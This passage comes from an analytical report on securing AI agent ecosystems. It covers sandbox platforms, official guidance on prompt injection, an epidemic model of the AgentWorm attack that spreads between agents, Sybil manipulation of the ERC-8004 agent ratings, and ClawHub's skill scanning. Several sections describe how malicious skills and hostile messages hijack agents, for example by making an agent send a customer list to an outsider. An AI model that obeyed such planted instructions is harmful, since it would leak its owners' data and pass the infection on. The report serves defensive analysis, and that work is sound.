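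Lin's announcement reports pilots at Red Hat and OpenAI but no attack trials. The pilots are weak evidence for other companies, because Red Hat and OpenAI helped to build the platform and have far more security staff than most. Lin also promised a reference architecture in the following weeks, to show how the protections work together, and version 1.0 later in 2026.

Other developers have arrived at similar designs:

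- NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. Its OpenShell component runs each agent in a sandbox and applies rules from outside the agent's process. A second component, Sentry, watches from separate hardware, so an attacker who controls the server can't easily switch it off. Vuksan, whose company is a partner, describes Sentry as a reference design that still has to become a product, and warns that it depends on NVIDIA's hardware.
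- OpenAI combines sandboxes, automatic review, separate agent identities and monitoring for its own persistent agents.
- Claude Code can restrict the files and network connections that shell commands use. Its file-editing tools and MCP servers run outside that sandbox and need their own limits.
- A centre at the United Nations University gives each user's agent an isolated workspace and browser. Two agents share the browsing, an arrangement meant to keep hostile text on a web page away from keys and other secrets.

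These designs all place the limits outside the model. That is consistent with the results of the AgentWorm trials, but the trials tested only one attack on one framework. They can't show how well any of these platforms would resist an attacker who had studied the platform.

### What official bodies advise

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software security advice, broadly supports the same approach. According to a summary by the security company Penligent, OWASP recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, isolating sessions, monitoring for unusual behaviour and having people review high-risk actions. It also recommends checking outside input, which is much harder for ordinary prose than for a web form.

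The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in a December 2025 article that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. It advised them to limit the consequences with safeguards that don't depend on the model, and suggested that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

The NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA, had already issued joint guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023. Those guidelines are older than OpenClaw and its marketplace, but they recommend restricting the actions an AI component can trigger. The US standards body NIST was at an earlier stage in its work on agents. In January 2026 it asked for evidence on how to secure them, and in February it proposed a project on their identity and authorisation.

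Penligent reports that Microsoft recommends treating OpenClaw as untrusted code that holds persistent credentials, and evaluating it only in full isolation, with dedicated low-privilege accounts and a plan for rebuilding the machine. These precautions are much stricter than OpenClaw's defaults.

This guidance helps a company choose controls but not rank them, because it doesn't measure how much each one reduces successful attacks. The AgentWorm trials provide a partial ranking for attacks that rewrite an agent's files. A sandbox comes first, followed by command limits, which stop some of the damage but not the spread. Written warnings are an extra. For theft through permitted accounts, narrower permissions would come first.

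### Banning agents or managing them

Many organisations avoid these decisions by banning agents. A ban costs little, needs no specialist staff, and immediately removes the risk from approved systems. It suits a company that has no one to maintain a sandbox or read the logs, especially if the agent would save only a few hours a week.

The main objection to a ban is that employees may use agents anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive at Zafran Security saw little chance of suppressing users' curiosity about OpenClaw. Bitdefender's data show that employees installed it without telling their IT departments, but not how many did so after a ban. An unapproved agent is also likely to be more dangerous than a managed one, because it probably runs with an employee's full access and no sandbox.

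Whether a ban is safer depends on how many agents would remain in use despite it, and how much riskier they would be than managed ones. Suppose a company would have 100 managed agents without a ban and 20 unapproved ones with it. If the possible damage is the same in both cases, the ban is safer unless an unapproved agent is more than five times as likely as a managed one to cause it. There are no good figures for either factor, but a company can at least estimate the number of unapproved agents by searching its own machines and network traffic.

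The organisation would need that search under either policy, because an agent can arrive without anyone choosing it, as happened with the hijacked Cline release. Banning one product also does little about the others. TechSpot notes that ChatGPT Work, Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Scout now offer much of what made OpenClaw popular. A ban also does not affect business partners' agents, which can still send false invoices to the organisation's employees.

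A company can also decide task by task whether to use an agent. The freight company might let an agent summarise public port notices, which requires no private data, and forbid agents that can make payments. The weekly report falls between the two. The company could reasonably let an agent write it with a restricted database login, a sandbox and a short list of approved skills. Until those are in place, a person would keep writing the report.

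## Can a shared ecosystem be secured without a central authority?

A shared ecosystem can handle some security functions without a central authority, but not all. Companies can check signatures and exchange warnings directly. Without a body whose decisions others accept, it is much harder to tell whether a hundred identities belong to one person, or to withdraw a harmful skill from everyone at once. Different bodies could handle different functions, and ClawHub already handles several for its own marketplace.

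### Why one company's precautions are not enough

If the freight company runs its agent in a sandbox and one of its carriers doesn't, AgentWorm could not take hold in the freight company's agent, but it could use the carrier's agent to reach the carrier's other customers. The carrier would bear only part of the damage (economists call the rest an externality), so it would have too little reason to pay for protection.

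An owner can even protect itself while leaving others in danger. For example, restricting shell commands stopped AgentWorm's harmful task but barely reduced its spread.

The epidemic model gives an idea of how many owners would have to act. Assume that a share *p* of agents run in perfect sandboxes, so they neither catch the worm nor pass it on, and that every agent is equally likely to meet any other. The worm then dies out if:

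k × s × (1 − p) ≤ γ / (1 − γ)

As before, *k* is the number of contacts per cycle, *s* is the worm's success rate, and γ is the share of infections that owners clean per cycle. The table uses five contacts per cycle and two success rates: 63%, from the AgentWorm trials, and 10%, for a future in which models resist infection much better.

| Infections cleaned per cycle | Agents that need a sandbox at 63% success | At 10% success |
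|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 89% |
| 20% | 92% | 50% |
| 50% | 68% | None |
| 75% | 5% | None |

The 68% figure assumes that each clean-up also catches agents infected during the same cycle. If it misses them, the right-hand side of the condition becomes γ, and the required share rises to 84%. With 5% clean-up, the required share is about 98% either way. Leaky sandboxes would raise the required shares, while small closed groups of agents would lower them. Nobody has measured how often real agents meet, so these numbers are illustrative and can't serve as targets.

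Voluntary protection may also stall before it reaches the threshold. At 50% clean-up in the model, 51% of agents are infected if nobody uses a sandbox. If 60% of agents are sandboxed, only 15% of the unsandboxed agents are infected. Their owners already benefit from other people's sandboxes, so they have less reason to use their own.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that frameworks turn the sandbox on by default and let owners opt out. That would protect owners who never open the settings. Of the 393 shared templates for agents' standing instructions that the researchers examined, 216 contained no security instructions, so owners are unlikely to secure their agents by copying other users' work.

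### Which functions need a common body

| Function | What organisations can do among themselves | What is hard without a common body |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Recognise partners they already know | Establish that two strangers are different parties |
| Provenance (where a skill came from) | Check a signature against a known publisher's key | Link an unknown publisher's key to a real person or company |
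| Reputation | Keep records of their own dealings | Combine ratings from strangers |
| Revocation | Block a skill or partner on their own systems | Withdraw it everywhere quickly |
| Incident sharing | Publish findings and warn their contacts | Reach unknown victims and make reluctant companies report |

### Identity and the Sybil attack

The freight company can recognise its three carriers without outside help. Each carrier can hand over its agent's public key at a meeting, and the company can check later messages against that key.

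This doesn't work for strangers. In 2002, Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, proved that a large open network without a trusted authority cannot prevent one party from posing as many, except under unrealistic conditions. A member of such a network has two ways to judge newcomers. It can test them itself, by setting each a task that uses up computing power or storage, or it can accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for. Douceur found weaknesses in both:

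- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass the tests as ρ different members.
- If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine and create any number of identities.
- If *q* members can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who controls *q* identities can use them to admit any number of others.
- If honest members do not coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can create one identity for every *q* honest members. With 1,000 honest members and 10 vouchers per newcomer, that makes 100.

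To prevent one member from posing as many, all members would need nearly equal resources and would have to test every identity at the same time. The number of members required to vouch for an identity would also have to exceed the number of dishonest members in the whole network. An open agent ecosystem can't meet these conditions, because agents run on anything from a laptop to a data centre and join whenever their owners like.

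The result undermines any safeguard that counts agents, because ten favourable reviews or most of the votes in a forum may all come from one attacker. The result does not affect the company's own record of whether a known carrier delivers on time.

Douceur also warns that networks without an official authority often depend on a hidden one, such as ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses. Skill marketplaces fit this description. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, ClawHub and SkillsDirectory identify publishers through their GitHub accounts, so they inherit GitHub's rules on who may open an account. Skills.sh has no publisher login and lists a skill once somebody has installed it using the registry's command-line tool with usage reporting switched on.

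*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that an authority can stop Sybil attacks only if it gives each participant exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check. The authority would also have to find and cancel stolen identities. For agents, it would make more sense to certify the company that runs them, since one company may have good reasons to run 50.

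### What a verified skill would add to a signed one

Publishers can sign their skills without a central authority because each can create its own key. But a valid signature does not make a package safe, as the Shai-Hulud variant in the Tensorlake package showed.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record of how thoroughly someone has checked a skill. Each skill would come with a signed manifest, a structured description that lists the skill's signer, version, permitted actions and one of four verification levels. The level would determine when the agent needs approval for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a payment.

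| Level | Basis | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Each one needs approval |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill | Listed actions go ahead; others need approval |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with simulated attacks | As above, but the session stops if the agent's actions do not match its log of approved ones |
| Formal | A computer-checked proof covers the skill's behaviour | As for tested skills |

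Each company would choose which signers to trust, so the scheme would need no central authority. It would also reduce approval fatigue, and the agent could not change a skill during a session. But somebody would still have to examine the skills. Most companies would probably rely on a few well-known reviewers, who would act as authorities in practice.

The scheme would not solve the confused deputy problem. If the delivery-report skill listed emailing the carriers as a permitted action, a hostile message could still get the agent to send the customer list to a carrier without approval. Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration and only sketches the tests for the level below it. His company, Enclawed, develops the software he based the proposal on.

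### Reputation on a public ledger

ERC-8004 is the largest attempt so far to give agents identities and reputations without a central operator. It is a standard for recording this information on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. A second registry stores ratings from other users.

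*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and about 155,000 ratings on three blockchains, from the launch on 29 January to 13 May 2026. A planned third registry, for independently checking agents' work, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
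| Agents with a valid description and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as part of a Sybil group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without ratings if those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The system prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can simply open another account and use that. Manipulation is easy because the registry's summary is a plain average and the ratings have almost no upper or lower limit. An attacker who wants to move an agent's average from *m* to a target τ, when it already has *n* ratings, needs to submit only one:

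required rating = (n + 1) × τ − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but the median agent would still need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

ERC-8004's designers warn users to choose which reviewers to count, and did not intend the raw average of reviewers' scores as a measure of trust. They expect others to build services that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

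The figures for Sybil groups are less certain than the rest. The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. Honest customers of one currency exchange might show the same pattern, so the figures could be too high. The study also doesn't establish that anyone lost money through false ratings. The sums at stake were small. Median payments per agent on Base were $0.70, though that is still 259 times the cost of a rating there.

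Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting only ratings that refer to a verifiable payment or task, and making influence more expensive where more money is at stake. A ledger could enforce both rules by itself, although an attacker could pay its own agent and get most of the money back. They also recommend limiting the influence of each person or company instead of each account. This requires either attested identities, which somebody has to issue, or guesses based on where the money came from.

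Identities on the ledger are also transferable, so a buyer can acquire an agent's number along with its good record.

*AgentValve* (2026) accepts that Sybil identities will exist and tries to limit the loss instead of improving the score. Agents decide how much they are willing to risk on the agents they know, and these limits form a network. If honest agents risk a total of €500 on a dishonest agent and everyone connected through it, that agent and a thousand false identities behind it can take at most €500 between them. The drawback is that an honest newcomer whom nobody knows can't get credit.

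### Revocation and shared warnings

Without a central authority, any company can still block a skill on its own machines, but revoking a skill this way is slow. Speed matters because, in the epidemic model, owners would have to clean about 76% of infections per cycle to stop AgentWorm if nobody used a sandbox. They could hardly manage that if each had to discover the infection alone. A shared warning could raise the clean-up rate for everyone if agents or their owners check for warnings after installation.

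Incident sharing is the easiest function to decentralise because anyone can publish a finding. Unit 42 shared its findings about malicious skills with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that use such information to protect their customers. Companies that are not customers of those members may learn about the findings later or not at all.

Voluntary sharing also depends on companies that would prefer to stay silent. After the Medicare breach, a common reporting point would have given OpenAI an obvious place to send its late warning, but only a legal duty could have set a deadline for sending it.

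### ClawHub as a partial centre

ClawHub's screening partnerships test in practice what a central body with limited powers can achieve. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported on the partnership with VirusTotal in February, after the ClawHavoc attacks. According to OpenClaw, VirusTotal compared each new skill with its database of known files, and a language model examined the package's behaviour. ClawHub then automatically approved harmless skills, added a warning to suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw cautioned that this was "not a silver bullet", because hostile instructions in ordinary language don't match any virus signature.

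The partnership with NVIDIA followed on 1 June and added SkillSpector. OpenClaw states that skills are now checked before they appear on the marketplace, whereas a new skill could previously appear while its VirusTotal scan was still running. A language model produces a verdict from the results of SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own rules, along with the skill's history. Each skill also gets a Skill Card that lists its publisher, origin, abilities and scan results. ClawHub verifies this information rather than relying on the publisher's description.

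OpenClaw published the results for 67,453 skill versions, which outside researchers can now study. The three scanners rarely agreed:

| Scanner | Share of all versions flagged | Share of the 206 "malicious" verdicts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 6.8% |
| VirusTotal | 7.8% | 72.8% |
| ClawHub's own rules | 6.6% | Not reported |

All three scanners flagged the same version in only 0.7% of cases. OpenClaw argues that each scanner detects a different kind of risk, which is plausible because VirusTotal scans for malware and SkillSpector also checks for excessive permissions. But VirusTotal's results are one of the inputs to the verdict, so the last column doesn't show which scanner is more accurate.

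SkillSpector seems mainly to have added warnings. ClawHub treats its findings as advice and does not block a skill because of them alone. The final verdict was "suspicious" for 25,504 versions, or 38%, which is too many for the warning to give users much help in choosing.

Malicious skills persisted after the first partnership. Unit 42 found five, including two that appeared on 17 May and copied ClawHavoc's false-prerequisite trick. ClawHub's audit passed one of these two and gave no verdict on the other. The security firm JFrog had publicly described a third skill in March, but ClawHub, which could have deleted it, apparently did not act on that information, and the skill was still available in mid-May. Marketplaces cannot shut down servers run by others, and a server from the original campaign was still running more than three months after researchers had exposed it.

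Unit 42's observations ended before NVIDIA's scanner arrived, so they can't show whether it would have caught these skills.

### The case against a single authority

A central authority would create a single point of failure. Moltbook exposed every account through one mistake, an open database. Holzbauer and colleagues found a smaller leak at ClawHub, which gave anyone who queried its servers the email addresses linked to publishers' GitHub accounts. Splitting functions between several bodies would limit the damage from one break-in. But decentralisation doesn't remove shared failures, since thousands of separate owners may run the same framework with the same flaw.

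Critics also worry that an authority might reject honest work or favour its own products. If ClawHub had treated SkillSpector's findings as binding, it would have blocked nearly half of the versions it scanned. This is a good argument against giving an authority broad powers, but ClawHub uses narrower ones. It blocked only the skills with a "malicious" verdict, about 0.3% of the total, and it lets publishers appeal.

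Review can also slow innovation. ClawHub scans thousands of releases a day, far too many to check by hand. Automatic checks avoid most of the delay, and an authority could reserve manual review for skills that handle payments or passwords.

Finally, no government has obvious jurisdiction. The freight company, a carrier, a skill's publisher and the marketplace may be in four different countries, and one country's regulator can't give orders in the others. But an authority doesn't have to be a government, as the web's certificate system shows.

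### Certificate authorities and package registries

Certificate authorities are organisations that confirm who controls a website's address. When a browser opens a secure page, it checks that an authority it trusts has signed the site's certificate. Many authorities operate in different countries, and the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which ones to accept. These makers can enforce their decisions worldwide without a treaty because people everywhere use their software.

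This arrangement has no single gatekeeper, but it has many points of failure, because most accepted authorities can issue a certificate for any website. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The makers of major browsers now expect authorities to record new certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for ones they never requested.

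Agent frameworks could use a system like web certificates to link an agent's key to a company, and public logs could show when a publisher's skill changed. But Xiong and colleagues note that web certificates authenticate an address and not the conduct of whoever holds it.

Package registries such as npm and PyPI each have central control over one programming language's packages. They control names, store copies and remove harmful packages, but have no power over each other. Skill registries have adopted only part of this model. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 listed skills whose files were no longer at the linked address. They recommend that registries keep unchangeable copies of skills, strengthen publisher logins, retire abandoned names and record more clearly where each skill came from, none of which requires a new institution.

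The fake Paperclip case suggested that an established registry can react faster to malware, but the worms on npm show that such a registry can't keep all malware out. In both systems, a central body handles a few narrow tasks, and outsiders can check some of its work. The objections to a single authority are weaker against such a body than against one that controls everything.

### Standards in late 2026

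Official work on common rules is still at an early stage. The US standards body NIST received more than 600 formal responses to its February paper on agent identity and authorisation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November, still describes the resulting demonstration project as planned. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST's AI centre also arranged sessions to hear about obstacles to using agents in finance, health care and education.

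NIST has started a series of articles on the subject. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for designing such systems.

Guidance on access tokens is further along. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the final recommendations cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. Agents also use such tokens, but the guidance is for government agencies and their cloud providers.

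Private organisations are working in parallel. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) describes efforts by GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, to add verifiable identity and human approval to agents' actions. GLEIF's identifiers could help certify the company behind an agent. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform already includes controls on identity and delegated authority. Companies may therefore settle on products before the standards are ready.

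These initiatives focus on who an agent is and what it may do. They would not give anyone the power to recall a harmful skill from every marketplace or to require a carrier to sandbox its agent. For now, the freight company would have to require sandboxing in its contracts with the carriers.
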